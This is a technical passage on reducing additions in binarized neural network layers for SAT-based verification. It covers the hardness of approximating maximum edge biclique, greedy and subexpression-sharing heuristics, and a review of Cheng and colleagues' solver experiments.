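For a single factoring, Cheng and colleagues prove that no fast algorithm can always find a nearly best grouping unless SAT is far easier than anyone has found it to be. Many other NP-hard problems do have fast algorithms that come close to the best answer, and close would be good enough here, since a circuit with 95% of the possible sharing is nearly as small as the best one. But the layers used in the proof look nothing like random layers, on which a simple search does well.

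### Approximation ratios

An algorithm approximates a maximization problem within a factor of c if, on every input, its answer is worth at least 1/c as much as the best answer. A factor-2 algorithm for 1-factoring would always find a factoring with at least half the largest possible saving. The factor describes the worst input, so an algorithm with a large factor can still do well on most inputs.

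A polynomial-time approximation scheme (PTAS) is a family of polynomial-time algorithms, one for every factor above 1, that each find a solution within that factor of the optimum. The polynomial may grow as the factor approaches 1. For example, a scheme could take time n¹⁰ to get within 10% of the optimum and n¹⁰⁰ to get within 1%, so a PTAS can be too slow to use in practice. A proof that no PTAS exists means that some fixed factor above 1 can't be achieved in polynomial time.

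### The reduction keeps the ratio

The previous section's reduction from maximum edge biclique (MEB) uses an extra neuron with weight 1 on every input to make the best saving in a layer equal the number of edges in a graph's largest biclique. A result about approximation also needs a way to turn a mediocre factoring back into a biclique that is no worse. Cheng and colleagues do this in their Theorem 3:

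1. Build the layer from the graph.
2. Run the approximation algorithm on the layer to get a factoring (I, J).
3. Add the extra neuron to I if it isn't there already, which can only raise the saving. Then take it out and return the vertices for the remaining neurons and for J.

These vertices form a biclique with (|I| − 1)·|J| edges, which equals the saving from the factoring. The two problems also have the same optimum, so the biclique is as close to optimal as the factoring.

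The small graph from the previous section shows why step 3 adds the extra neuron first. Vertex P has edges to all five right vertices and Q has edges to the first three, so the largest biclique has six edges. Suppose the algorithm returns neurons P and Q with inputs 1 to 3. These form the six-edge biclique, but the saving is only 3. Adding the extra neuron raises the saving to 6, which matches the number of edges. If the algorithm instead returns P and the extra neuron with all five inputs, the saving is 5, and P and its inputs form a biclique with five edges, which is five-sixths of the optimum.

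A PTAS for 1-factoring would therefore give a PTAS for MEB. Ambühl, Mastrolilli and Svensson (2011) had already shown in *Inapproximability Results for Maximum Edge Biclique, Minimum Linear Arrangement, and Sparsest Cut* that a PTAS for MEB would give, for every ε > 0, a randomized algorithm that decides SAT instances of size n in time 2^(n^ε).

This is a weaker conclusion than P = NP, because the reduction takes more than polynomial time. It can turn a formula of size n into a graph with roughly 2^(n^ε) vertices, and even a polynomial-time algorithm needs roughly that much time just to read the graph.

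### Any constant factor is as hard as a PTAS

Theorem 3 is stated only for a PTAS, but it also rules out every constant-factor approximation, because any constant-factor algorithm for MEB can be turned into a PTAS by running it on a larger graph.

The square of a bipartite graph G is a bipartite graph whose left vertices are the ordered pairs of left vertices of G and whose right vertices are the ordered pairs of right vertices. An edge joins a left pair to a right pair if G has an edge between their first members and another between their second members. If the largest biclique in G has e edges, the largest in the square has e². It can't have more, because the first members of any biclique in the square form a biclique in G, as do the second members, and each of these has at most e edges.

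The k-th power works the same way with lists of k vertices, and its largest biclique has e^k edges. Suppose an algorithm always finds at least half the optimum. On the seventh power it finds a biclique with at least e⁷/2 edges, and at least one of the seven positions gives a biclique in G with at least e/2^(1/7) edges, about 91% of the optimum. To get within 1%, the algorithm would have to run on the 69th power. The running time would be impractical but still polynomial, so the method counts as a PTAS.

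### Stronger results for bicliques

Researchers have ruled out much larger factors for MEB under various assumptions. In *Inapproximability of Maximum Biclique Problems, Minimum k-Cut and Densest At-Least-k-Subgraph*, Manurangsi (2017) surveys earlier results by Feige, by Feige and Kogan, by Ambühl and colleagues, and by Bhangale and colleagues, and adds a new one. In the table, n is the number of vertices.

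| Result | Factor ruled out | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Feige (2002) | n^ε for some ε > 0 | No polynomial-time algorithm can refute random 3SAT formulas |
| Feige and Kogan (2004) | 2^((log n)^ε) for some ε > 0 | For some δ > 0, no algorithm solves 3SAT in time 2^(n^(3/4+δ)) |
| Ambühl and colleagues (2011) | n^ε for some ε > 0 | For some δ > 0, no randomized algorithm solves 3SAT in time 2^(n^δ) |
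| Bhangale and colleagues (2016) | n^(1−ε) for every ε > 0 | Strong Unique Games Conjecture, and NP is not contained in BPP |
| Manurangsi (2017) | n^(1−ε) for every ε > 0 | Small Set Expansion Hypothesis, and NP is not contained in BPP |

BPP is the class of problems that randomized algorithms can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error.

The difference between "some ε" and "every ε" is large. If ε is 0.1, then for a graph with 1,000 vertices, n^ε is only about 2, while n^(1−ε) is about 501. These bounds describe how the factor grows for very large graphs, so they don't apply to any particular size, but the last two rows leave almost no room for a useful guarantee. Picking the single vertex with the most neighbors gets within a factor of n, and the best known algorithms improve on that only by a power of log n.

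Manurangsi's result uses the expansion of a set of vertices, the share of the edges at those vertices that lead out of the set. A close-knit group of friends in a social network has low expansion. The Small Set Expansion Hypothesis (SSEH) is the conjecture that it is NP-hard to distinguish a graph in which some small set has expansion near 0 from one in which every set of that size has expansion near 1.

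This connection between SSEH and bicliques uses hypergraphs, in which an edge can join more than two vertices. Manurangsi proves that, if SSEH holds, it is NP-hard to distinguish two kinds of hypergraph. In the first, the vertices split into two equal halves, each of which fully contains nearly half the hyperedges. In the second, no set of up to half the vertices fully contains more than a tiny fraction ε of the hyperedges.

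The bipartite graph built from such a hypergraph has one vertex on each side for every hyperedge. A left vertex and a right vertex are joined if their hyperedges have no vertex in common. A hypergraph of the first kind gives a biclique with nearly half of each side. Its left side comes from the hyperedges within one half of the hypergraph's vertices, and its right side from those within the other half. In the second kind, the left hyperedges of any biclique share no vertices with the right ones. One of the two groups covers at most half the hypergraph's vertices, so that side of the biclique contains at most a fraction ε of the hyperedges.

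Jain (2019), in *Inapproximability of Additive Weak Contraction under SSEH and STRONG UGC*, restates this gap for graphs with n vertices on each side. With ε = 0.01, either some biclique has at least 0.24n² edges or none has more than 0.01n², a factor of 24. Smaller values of ε give any constant factor, assuming only SSEH and P ≠ NP. To reach a factor of n^(1−ε), Manurangsi takes a high power of the graph and keeps only a random sample of its vertices, since the full power would be too large. Because of this sampling, the result in the last row also needs an assumption about randomized algorithms.

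All these results carry over to factoring. If the layer may have missing connections, the approximation ratios stay the same, because Cheng and colleagues' reduction preserves them and adds only one neuron. Under SSEH, therefore, even if a layer contains a factoring in which nearly half the neurons agree on nearly half the inputs, no polynomial-time algorithm can be relied on to find one that saves even a hundredth as much.

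Fully connected layers need the construction from the previous section, which replaces each missing edge with an M × M Hadamard matrix. Accidental agreements then distort the result by at most the number of blocks divided by √M, measured in edges of the biclique. A larger M makes this error as small as desired, so every constant-factor result still holds. Larger factors become weaker relative to the size of the layer. A graph with n vertices on each side has n² blocks, so M must be about n⁴ and the layer has about n⁵ neurons, which makes a factor near n only about the fifth root of the number of neurons.

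Tan proved, with the same loss, that no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the biclique problem with edge weights of ±1 within a factor of n^(1/5−ε), unless randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP quickly. The proof needs no special conjecture, but it concerns a problem in which a biclique may include edges with negative weight, whereas a factoring can't include disagreements.

### What changed in 2026

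The appendix of Cheng and colleagues' paper attributes the MEB result to "the exponential time hypothesis" (ETH), which states that 3SAT with n variables requires time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. ETH is false. According to Computational Complexity, the algorithm OpenAI announced in October 2026 takes time 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)), up to a polynomial factor. Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) independently refuted ETH with an algorithm that one of the company's research models found without human input.

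Theorem 3 is unaffected because it assumes much less than ETH. It requires only that, for some ε above 0, no randomized algorithm solves SAT in time 2^(n^ε). The new algorithms are far too slow to refute this. For a formula with 2¹⁰⁰ variables, and ignoring constants, their exponent is about 0.66n, while n^0.9 would be n/1,024 and √n would be n/2⁵⁰. Fortnow similarly notes on Computational Complexity that fast enough algorithms for all of NP would need an exponent of n^(o(1)), which is smaller than any fixed positive power of n. A PTAS for 1-factoring would give roughly such an exponent.

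In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose replacing ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which dates from 1990. They measure a problem by its power index, the smallest α for which algorithms can solve inputs of length L in about 2^(L^α) steps. Under SH, SAT has a power index of exactly 1, which the new algorithms don't contradict. If SH also fails, they suggest assuming only that the index is positive. Theorem 3 needs only this weaker assumption, extended to randomized algorithms, so it would still apply if SAT had an algorithm with an exponent of √n. Feige and Kogan's result would not, because it needs an exponent above n^(3/4).

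In late November 2026, *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) still used SH as a working hypothesis, which suggests that nobody had found a much faster algorithm by then.

One result for bicliques did lose its basis, an earlier reduction for finding dense subgraphs. Manurangsi had noted that this reduction ruled out a factor of nearly n^ε for MEB if ETH holds. Brunner and colleagues report a revised version for dense subgraphs that uses SH and rules out a factor of 2^((log n)^(1−ε)). The same approach probably works for bicliques, although they don't say so.

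The other major development in October was OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the last two rows of the table. In a unique game, each edge of a graph carries a rule under which the label at one end determines the label at the other. The conjecture states that it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which some labeling satisfies nearly all the rules from games in which no labeling satisfies more than a few. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the proof as one of 372 results released on a single day.

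Even a complete proof would not establish either assumption in the table, since both are stronger. The strong Unique Games Conjecture also requires that, in the games where few rules can be satisfied, even a small set of vertices on one side has almost all of the other side as neighbors. The theorem's abstract in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) describes a reduction from 3SAT to unique games but mentions no such condition, so the strong version appears to be open.

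SSEH implies the ordinary conjecture, but the reverse isn't known. In *Reductions Between Expansion Problems* (2010), Raghavendra, Steurer and Tulsiani proved that SSEH is equivalent to the conjecture restricted to games that meet a fairly mild expansion condition. To settle SSEH, the October proof would have to produce games of that kind. Two papers from November 2026, *Flows in High Degree Places* and *Two (2+ε)-Approximation Algorithms for Minimum Spanning Tree Interdiction*, still state SSEH as an unproved hypothesis.

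So it remains unknown whether approximating MEB within some constant factor is NP-hard without further assumptions. A direct proof of hardness might come before SSEH is settled. The OpenAI collection lists a hardness result for uniform sparsest cut, which Manurangsi gives as an example of a problem where reductions from unique games tend to fail. According to *Graph Partitioning with Demands*, though, that result has not yet been verified in Lean.

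### What a quick search can guarantee

Comparing every pair of neurons and choosing the best pair gives a factoring that saves at least 1/(m − 1) as much as the best factoring, where m is the number of neurons. Suppose the best factoring has neurons I and inputs J. It saves (|I| − 1) · |J|, which is at most (m − 1) · |J| because |I| is at most m. Any two neurons in I agree on all of J, so the best pair saves at least |J|.

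For a layer with 1,000 neurons, this guarantees only 1/999 of the optimum. Trying all groups of up to three neurons raises the guarantee to 2/999. For a layer with m neurons, trying all groups of up to g neurons guarantees (g − 1)/(m − 1) of the optimum, but the time grows roughly as m^g, so this soon becomes too slow as g increases.

The guarantee is extremely pessimistic for random weights. In a layer with 1,000 neurons and 2,352 inputs, the estimated saving is about 1,290 for the best pair and about 1,420 for the best factoring of any size (see the previous section), so the best pair is within about 10% of the optimum.

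Those estimates assume random weights, but a simple calculation gives an upper bound for any particular layer. If the neurons in I all have the same weights on the inputs in J, then |I|·|J| is at most s², where s is the largest singular value of the layer's matrix of ±1 weights, the most by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

The proof uses two vectors. The first has a 1 for each neuron in I and a 0 for every other neuron. The second has, for each input in J, the weight that the neurons in I share there, and a 0 for every other input. Multiplying the matrix by both vectors, one on each side, gives |I|·|J|, because each pair of a neuron in I and an input in J contributes 1. By the definition of s, this total is at most s times the product of the vectors' lengths, √|I| and √|J|. Dividing by √(|I|·|J|) and squaring gives the bound |I|·|J| ≤ s². For an M × M Hadamard matrix, s² is M, so this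 is the same inequality that limits accidental agreements in the hardness construction.

For a random layer of 1,000 by 2,352, s is close to √1,000 + √2,352, or about 80, so no factoring can save more than about 6,400. The best pair is therefore provably within a factor of 5 of the optimum, rather than a factor of 999. A computer can find s for a layer of this size in seconds. Trained layers could have a larger s, which would weaken the bound. Cheng and colleagues don't report the singular values of their networks.

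Exact solvers for MEB are another option. In *Maximum Biclique Search at Billion Scale*, Lyu, Qin and colleagues (2020) found maximum bicliques in real networks, including one with over 300 million vertices and 1.3 billion edges. That network is very sparse: its vertices average about nine neighbors. Sparseness helps because a vertex with fewer than t neighbors can't belong to a biclique with t vertices on the other side, so a solver that has found a large biclique can discard most of the graph.

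The graphs that arise from factoring are much smaller but dense. With random weights, comparing one reference neuron with the other 999 gives about 1.2 million edges, half of those possible. Each neuron has about 1,176 neighbors, so this rule discards almost nothing, and the solver has to repeat the search for each reference neuron. Success on sparse networks is therefore poor evidence that such a solver could handle a layer of a BNN.

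### One factoring or many

Theorem 3 also holds for any fixed number k of factorings, at least when connections may be missing. The proof uses k copies of the hard layer with no connections between them. Neurons in different copies share no inputs, so every useful factoring stays inside one copy, and the best total saving is k times the best single saving. If an algorithm gets within a factor of c of that total, at least one of its k factorings saves within a factor of c of the best single saving.

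But the problem usually becomes trivial once k reaches twice the number of inputs, because the one-input factorings described earlier then give the highest total saving, and a program can write them down in one pass. The hardness proof therefore has little relevance for large k. The score is also a poor guide for large k, because these factorings avoid no additions.

The number of additions is a better measure, and the results for it are less discouraging. By the earlier estimates for a layer of 1,000 by 2,352, dividing the inputs into short segments with nested counts takes at most about 5.5 times as many additions as the smallest possible circuit for most weight tables.

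A perfect algorithm for 1-factoring would help very little with this, because the best single factoring on a random layer saves about 1,420 of 2,352,000 weights, or 0.06%.

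## How do heuristics find groupings?

A single factoring may save very little, so a practical method has to quickly find many factorings that don't overlap. Cheng and colleagues use a greedy algorithm that goes through the neurons one at a time, takes the best factoring it can find for each, and never revises a choice.

### The algorithm

1. Take the next neuron, i. For every input, list the neurons that have the same weight as i there, including i itself. Leave out any neuron whose weight at that input already belongs to a chosen factoring.
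2. Take one of i's unused weights, at input j. Cut every list down to the neurons that are also on j's list. Each list now holds the neurons that agree with i on two inputs, j and one other.
3. For each shortened list, find all the inputs whose own lists contain every neuron on it. Those neurons and those inputs form a factoring.
4. Keep the factoring with the greatest saving.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for i's other unused weights, and keep the best factoring overall.
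6. Mark all the weights in that factoring as used, and move on to the next neuron.

Cheng and colleagues intend every factoring from steps 2 to 4 to include i's weight at input j. This can fail if an earlier factoring has already used i's weight at the second input, because i is then missing from that input's list. The result is still a valid factoring, but of other neurons.

### The three-neuron example

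In the three-neuron layer from earlier, the weights on inputs 0 to 5 are 110010 for neuron 1, 100001 for neuron 2 and 001001 for neuron 3. The algorithm starts with neuron 1 and input 0.

| Input | Neurons that agree with neuron 1 | Also on input 0's list | Inputs covered | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 0, 2, 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | all six | 0 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 0, 2, 3 | 3 |
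| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 0, 2, 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | all six | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | all six | 0 |

Starting from neuron 1's other weights gives nothing better. Input 3 adds one new candidate, all three neurons on input 3 alone, but that saves only 2. The algorithm therefore chooses ({1,2}, {0,2,3}) first, which saves 3. The layer also has a factoring that saves 4, ({2,3}, {1,3,4,5}), but the algorithm doesn't consider it at this stage because neuron 1 isn't in it.

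When the algorithm reaches neuron 2, that factoring is no longer available because neuron 2's weight on input 3 is already in use. Neuron 2 has unused weights on inputs 1, 4 and 5, and neuron 3 has the same weights on all three. The algorithm therefore chooses ({2,3}, {1,4,5}) second, with a saving of 3. Neuron 3 then has no other neuron left to share with.

The total saving is 6, which matches the optimum Cheng and colleagues give for two factorings. Both solutions need 11 additions. By the gate count used earlier, the greedy circuit is slightly smaller, with 41 gates instead of 42.

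### Running time and regions

Step 3 takes most of the time. In a layer with m neurons and n inputs, each starting weight has n shortened lists. The algorithm compares each of these with all n lists and checks up to m neurons per comparison, which takes about mn² steps. A layer has mn starting weights, so the total is about m²n³ steps.

For an MNIST layer with 100 neurons and 784 inputs, that is 4.8 trillion steps, or about 80 minutes at a billion steps a second. For the first layer of the largest traffic sign network, with 1,000 neurons and 2,352 inputs, it is 1.3 × 10¹⁶ steps, or 150 days. A program can store each list as a string of bits and compare 64 neurons at once, which reduces the time to about two minutes for the MNIST layer and two and a half days for the traffic sign layer.

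Cheng and colleagues split the weight table of a large layer into smaller regions and run the algorithm on all of them in parallel. If each region covers *a* neurons and *b* inputs, the total work falls to about *m·n·a·b²* steps. They don't give the region sizes they used, but if the traffic sign layer were split into 240 regions of 100 by 98, even the simple version would take about 38 minutes on one core, or roughly two minutes on the 18 cores they had.

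Cutting has a small drawback: a factoring can't extend beyond its region, so two neurons that share 1,176 inputs need a separate factoring in each of 24 regions and have to add up 24 partial counts. But it lets the algorithm choose one factoring per neuron in every region, instead of one per neuron in the whole layer.

### Groups that two inputs can't single out

Every group the algorithm considers consists of the neurons that agree with neuron i on two inputs. This works well when there are few neurons, but when there are many, the groups are large and their neurons rarely all agree on any other input.

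Suppose the MNIST layer had random weights. About 25 of the other 99 neurons would agree with neuron i on any two given inputs. The chance that all 25 also agree with it on a given third input is one in 34 million, so the factoring covers only two inputs and saves about 50. The best of the 307,000 pairs of inputs saves about 92. But the neuron most similar to i agrees with it on about 427 inputs, so pairing those two neurons would save more than four times as much. The algorithm misses this pairing because on any two inputs where the two neurons agree, at least one of the other 98 neurons agrees with them too. Over the whole layer, the algorithm would avoid at most about 6% of the additions.

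To find a given pair of neurons, the algorithm needs two inputs on which the pair agree and every other neuron disagrees with them at least once. For a layer with n inputs, m neurons and random weights, the expected number of such input pairs is n(n − 1)/2 × ¼ × (¾)^(m−2). With 784 inputs, this drops below one at about 41 neurons. Splitting a layer into narrow bands of neurons can therefore improve the result as well as the speed. With bands of 20 neurons, the first factoring would save about 450 instead of 92, and the search would take a fifth of the time.

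Trained layers may suit the algorithm better. Some pixels near the border of an MNIST image are black in every training image. Training pushes all of a neuron's weights on those pixels in the same direction, and they may end up equal. Any two neurons would then agree on all of these pixels or on none. If 60 pixels behaved this way, the algorithm would need only two of those pixels to find a group of about 50 neurons that agree on all 60, for a saving of 49 × 60 = 2,940. Cheng and colleagues don't report the savings their algorithm found, so it is unclear how closely their layers resembled either case.

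### A case where the greedy choice loses

Even when the algorithm sees all the good factorings, it can choose badly among them. Here is a small layer where that happens:

| | Inputs 1–3 | Inputs 4–7 | Input 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 0 1 | 1 0 0 1 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 0 1 | 1 0 0 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | 1 0 1 | 0 1 1 0 | 1 |

For neuron 1, the algorithm can group all three neurons on inputs 1 to 3, which saves 6, or neurons 1 and 2 on inputs 1 to 7, which saves 7. It chooses the second. Neuron 3 can then share only input 8 with neuron 2, so the total saving is 8. Grouping all three neurons on inputs 1 to 3, and then neurons 1 and 2 on inputs 4 to 7, would have saved 10. The resulting circuit would need 14 additions, one fewer than the greedy circuit.

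The result depends on the order in which the algorithm takes the neurons. If it starts with neuron 3 and then takes neurons 1 and 2, it finds both better factorings and a third on input 8, for a total of 11, which is the maximum. Running it in several random orders and keeping the best result would be an easy improvement.

### Wider searches

Data miners have a similar problem when they search shopping records for products that people buy together. They call a set of products closed if no other product appears in every basket that contains the set. Here, the baskets are the neurons other than i, and each contains the inputs on which that neuron agrees with i. The best single factoring that includes i always has a closed set of inputs, because any further shared input would increase the saving.

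In these terms, the greedy algorithm searches only the closed sets generated by two inputs. A full search would also cover those generated by three or more, which would guarantee finding the best factoring. However, the number of closed sets can grow exponentially, so a full search has the same problem on dense layers as exact biclique solvers.

Starting from two neurons instead of two inputs takes far fewer steps. Comparing all 4,950 pairs of neurons in the MNIST layer takes about 3.9 million steps, while the greedy algorithm takes 4.8 trillion. With random weights, comparing pairs of neurons finds a factoring that saves about 440.

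Integer programming addresses the other weakness, the choice among overlapping factorings. The program has one variable for each candidate factoring, equal to 1 if it is chosen and 0 if not. It maximizes the total saving while choosing at most k factorings, no two of which share a weight. The candidates must include trimmed factorings, such as neurons 1 and 2 on inputs 4 to 7 above, so the list is very long for a real layer.

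Sun and colleagues mention a related method, AURA, which uses 0-1 linear programming to simplify multiplication by a fixed matrix but only approximates the product. A small error may not matter when a network classifies images, but a verifier that used the approximation would be proving something about a different network.

### Common subexpressions

Compilers have long used common-subexpression elimination, which finds calculations that a program repeats so that the program can do them once and reuse the result. *Unrolling Ternary Neural Networks* (2019) applies this technique to networks with weights of −1, 0 and +1. Its top-down method finds the pair of terms that occurs in the most sums, computes it once, and replaces it everywhere with a new term. It repeats this until no pair occurs more than once.

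The new terms can become part of later pairs, so shared counts can contain smaller shared counts. In the eight-input layer above, the method first builds a count of inputs 1 to 3 for all three neurons. It can then add inputs 4 to 7 to that count for neurons 1 and 2. This takes 13 additions in total, one fewer than the best set of factorings, which can't nest.

The bottom-up method compares whole sums instead, and takes out the largest part that two of them have in common. These are the results for three layers of an image classifier in which about three-quarters of the weights are zero, except in the first layer, where about half are:

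| Layer | Inputs × outputs | Adders before | Adders, top-down | Adders, bottom-up | Time, top-down | Time, bottom-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 × 64 | 731 | 295 | 295 | 0.4 s | 0.5 s |
| 2 | 576 × 64 | 8,432 | 3,782 | 3,686 | 24 s | 64 s |
| 6 | 2,304 × 256 | 144,813 | 62,653 | 63,832 | 7.4 hours | 41 hours |

Both methods remove more than half the adders in these layers. A third method, RPAG, searches more broadly. It took about a minute on the first layer but was infeasible on the others. On the first layer, it had the lowest combined number of adders and registers, which store values between clock cycles, but the bottom-up method's circuit used less of the FPGA. A combinational circuit for a verifier has no registers, and RPAG did worse when counting only adders, with 451.

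The largest BNN has a layer with 2,352 inputs and 1,000 neurons, which has 16 times as many nonzero weights as layer 6 in the table. Even the top-down method would require cutting this layer into regions.

The evidence is mixed on whether ordinary synthesis software finds this sharing unaided. In *Unrolling Ternary Neural Networks*, the synthesis program Vivado optimized each layer for area, with and without subexpression elimination beforehand. Layers that went through elimination first used 37% to 59% fewer of the FPGA's lookup tables, the small blocks that implement its logic. In *Hardware Generation and Exploration of Lookup Table-Based Accelerators for 1.58-bit LLM Inference* (2026), optimization tools found some of the sharing by themselves, but not when registers divided the adder tree into many stages. A verifier's circuit has no such stages, so ABC might find more than Vivado did.

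Sun and colleagues also use greedy subexpression elimination, after linking similar neurons into a tree. On random 16 × 16 matrices of 8-bit numbers, their program needed 343 adders on average and took 13 milliseconds. The best earlier method needed 338 adders but took 20 minutes, though on an older processor. They do not look one step ahead before choosing each pair, because earlier work found that looking ahead reduces the number of adders by less than 2%. More careful greedy choices therefore seem to save few adders on matrices like these.

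The gains were smaller on trained networks, where their method reduced lookup tables by about 10% in a network that classifies particle jets and by about a quarter in one that recognizes house numbers. *hls4ml* (2025), which describes the FPGA toolkit that includes the method, reports a reduction of up to about a third. For a network with one-bit inputs, Sun and colleagues left out the first layers because simple logic already handles them efficiently. All the inputs to a BNN's hidden layers are single bits, so these reductions may not carry over to BNNs.

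Binary weights guarantee a reduction in additions if the shared pairs may include a minus sign. With weights written as ±1, every neuron uses x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂, or the negative of one of them, so two additions are enough to cover this pair of inputs for the whole layer. Pairing all 784 inputs this way reduces the MNIST layer from 78,300 additions to about 39,900, whatever the weights are.

### Computing one neuron from another

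Designers of BNN chips often instead compute one neuron's count in full and then correct it to get the next neuron's count. Suppose two neurons have different weights on d inputs, and p of those inputs match the second neuron's weights. The other d − p match the first neuron's. The second count is therefore the first count − (d − p) + p, or the first count − d + 2p, so only those d inputs need counting again.

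The amount of computation depends on the order in which neurons are computed, since each neuron should follow a similar one. Fu and colleagues treat the kernels in a convolutional layer as points, with the number of differing weights as the distance, and look for a short path through all of them. Finding the shortest path is itself NP-hard, so they build one greedily, in groups of 64 kernels. The reordered design ran 1.26 times as fast on average. Their headline figure, 80% less computation, comes from a different method that reuses results between neighboring parts of an image. A verifier can't use this method because it has to cover all images, including those whose neighboring parts have nothing in common.

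A path is unnecessarily restrictive because several neurons' computations can start from the same neuron's result. *MST-compression* (Vo, Tran and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the smallest total distance that connects all the neurons. Every path through all the neurons is also a spanning tree, so the minimum tree's total distance is never larger than the shortest path's. The tree is also easy to find, in time proportional to the square of the number of neurons.

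They compared the two on six layers of a trained network with 16 output channels each. In the first layer, the tree needed 1.07 million bit operations and the path 1.08 million, but finding the tree took 0.02 seconds and finding the path took 31 seconds. Computing every channel separately would take about 2.36 million operations, so most of the saving comes from correcting one channel's count to get another's, and very little from the better order. The figures imply that linked channels differed on about 60 of their 144 weights. With random weights they would differ on about 62, so training had added almost no similarity.

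Vo and colleagues then retrained networks to make their channels more alike, which cut bit operations by up to 5.5 times with some loss of accuracy. Retraining could help someone designing a network to be verified, but not someone who has to verify an existing one.

In the three-neuron example, the tree links neuron 2 to both others. Neuron 2's count takes five additions, neuron 3's correction takes two, and neuron 1's correction takes three. The total is 10, one fewer than with two factorings.

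### Grouping inputs for a few neurons at a time

The largest reductions come from Dehghankar and colleagues' matrix multiplication method, which adds together the inputs that have the same pattern of weights across a block of k neurons. There are at most 2^k patterns, and the program combines their sums into the k results. The improved version of the method does this by repeatedly adding neighboring sums in pairs, which takes about 2 × 2^k additions instead of k × 2^k. Sorting the inputs by pattern takes time proportional to the number of weights and is needed only once per network.

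Each neuron adds or subtracts a group's sum as a whole. The neurons in a block don't need to have any weights in common, so this differs from factoring in the sense of Cheng and colleagues. Putting inputs with opposite patterns in the same group reduces the number of groups further. In the three-neuron example, the groups become {1,4,5}, {0,2} and {3}, and the layer takes seven additions, as few as any method considered so far. *Hardware Generation and Exploration of Lookup Table-Based Accelerators for 1.58-bit LLM Inference* uses the same symmetry to halve its tables of partial sums.

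The table gives estimates for a layer of 100 neurons and 784 inputs with random weights. They are calculated from the descriptions of the methods, not taken from published results.

| Method | Additions | Avoided |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 78,300 | 0% |
| Greedy factoring, whole layer at once | at least 73,700 | at most 6% |
| Pairs of inputs, with minus signs | 39,900 | 49% |
| Minimum spanning tree | 36,000 | 54% |
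| Six-input segments with nesting and minus signs | 18,700 | 76% |
| Blocks of seven neurons | 13,000 | 83% |

Blocks of neurons also reduce the number of full adders by about three-quarters. Most of the full adders in the original circuit add single bits, and a block does these additions once for seven neurons. Short segments of inputs do worse when measured in full adders, as they did in the larger layer earlier.

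Published speedups are a less reliable guide to circuit size. Dehghankar and colleagues report that language models with weights of −1, 0 and +1 ran up to 5.24 times as fast on an ordinary processor, and *RSR-core* reports up to 62 times with a more carefully engineered version. On a graphics processor, where the competing software is better optimized, *RSR-core* reports generating text at most 1.9 times as fast.

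Pittet, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SSR*, show how much of such a speedup can come from programming. They modified the method to skip inputs to which a whole block gives zero weight. In plain code, this was 1.03 to 2.9 times as fast as Dehghankar and colleagues' version, depending on how many weights were zero. After they rewrote it to use the processor's vector instructions, it was 4.9 to 20 times as fast, but this only matched the speed of an existing general-purpose library for sparse matrices. Vector instructions don't shrink a circuit, and a BNN has no zero weights to skip, so these changes would help a verifier little.

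## How much does sharing speed up verification?

In the 2017 experiment by Cheng and colleagues, sharing made the solver more than twice as fast on six of the seven questions it could answer with or without sharing, and slower on the seventh. With sharing, the solver also answered five questions that it had failed to answer with the direct translation. However, most of the questions were easy, and nobody appears to have published a replication.

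### The experiment

Cheng and colleagues tested one network trained on MNIST digits and two trained on German traffic signs. Each question was whether any image could make the scores of two particular classes both reach some threshold. For each question, they ran the solver on two formulas, one from the direct translation and one from a circuit with the factorings that their greedy algorithm found. They used a cloud machine with 18 cores and 250 GB of memory, and limited each run to 90 minutes.

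| Network | Threshold for both scores | Answer | Direct | With sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 (784 inputs, 3 × 100 neurons) | 18 of 100 | satisfiable | 2m16s | 54s |
| MNIST 1 | 60 of 100 | satisfiable | timeout | 10m50s |
| MNIST 1 | 90 of 100 | unsatisfiable | 2m05s | 1m00s |
| Traffic 2 (2,352 inputs, 3 × 500) | 90 of 500 | satisfiable | 10m28s | 4m09s |
| Traffic 2 | 300 of 500 | unknown | timeout | timeout |
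| Traffic 2 | 475 of 500 | unsatisfiable | 31m25s | 41m09s |
| Traffic 3 (2,352 inputs, 3 × 1,000) | 120, 180, 300 and 400 of 1,000 | satisfiable | out of memory | 9m28s to 9m44s |

"Satisfiable" means the solver found such an image. The table leaves out three satisfiable questions, at 30 for MNIST and at 150 and 200 for the smaller traffic sign network. Sharing made the solver 2.2 to 2.5 times as fast on these three.

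Sharing made six of the seven questions 2.1 to 2.5 times faster. The seventh took 31% longer, and because it was also the longest run, it cancelled much of the gain. Together, the seven questions took 70 minutes with the direct translation and 57 with sharing.

The result for the largest network is the most reliable. With sharing, the solver answered all four problems that it had failed on without sharing. Luck is unlikely to explain this, because memory use depends mostly on the size of the formula. Running the solver with fewer threads might have had the same effect, but Cheng and colleagues don't report trying it.

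Solving times are less reliable because Cheng and colleagues give only one time per formula, and a solver's time can change greatly with its random seed or the order of the clauses. This is especially true of satisfiable formulas, where the solver stops as soon as it finds a solution. Six similar speedups are hard to attribute to chance, but chance could explain much of the single drop from over 90 minutes to under 11, on the MNIST question at 60, and much of the single slowdown.

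### Where the speedup came from

The four times for the largest network are within 3% of one another, although the thresholds range from 120 to 400. On the MNIST network, the direct translation took about as long to prove that no image reaches 90 as to find one that reaches 18. These similar times suggest that much of each run went to work that doesn't depend on the threshold, such as simplifying the formula, and that the search was short. If so, the typical speedup came from giving the solver less to process, and is weak evidence about whether sharing makes the reasoning easier.

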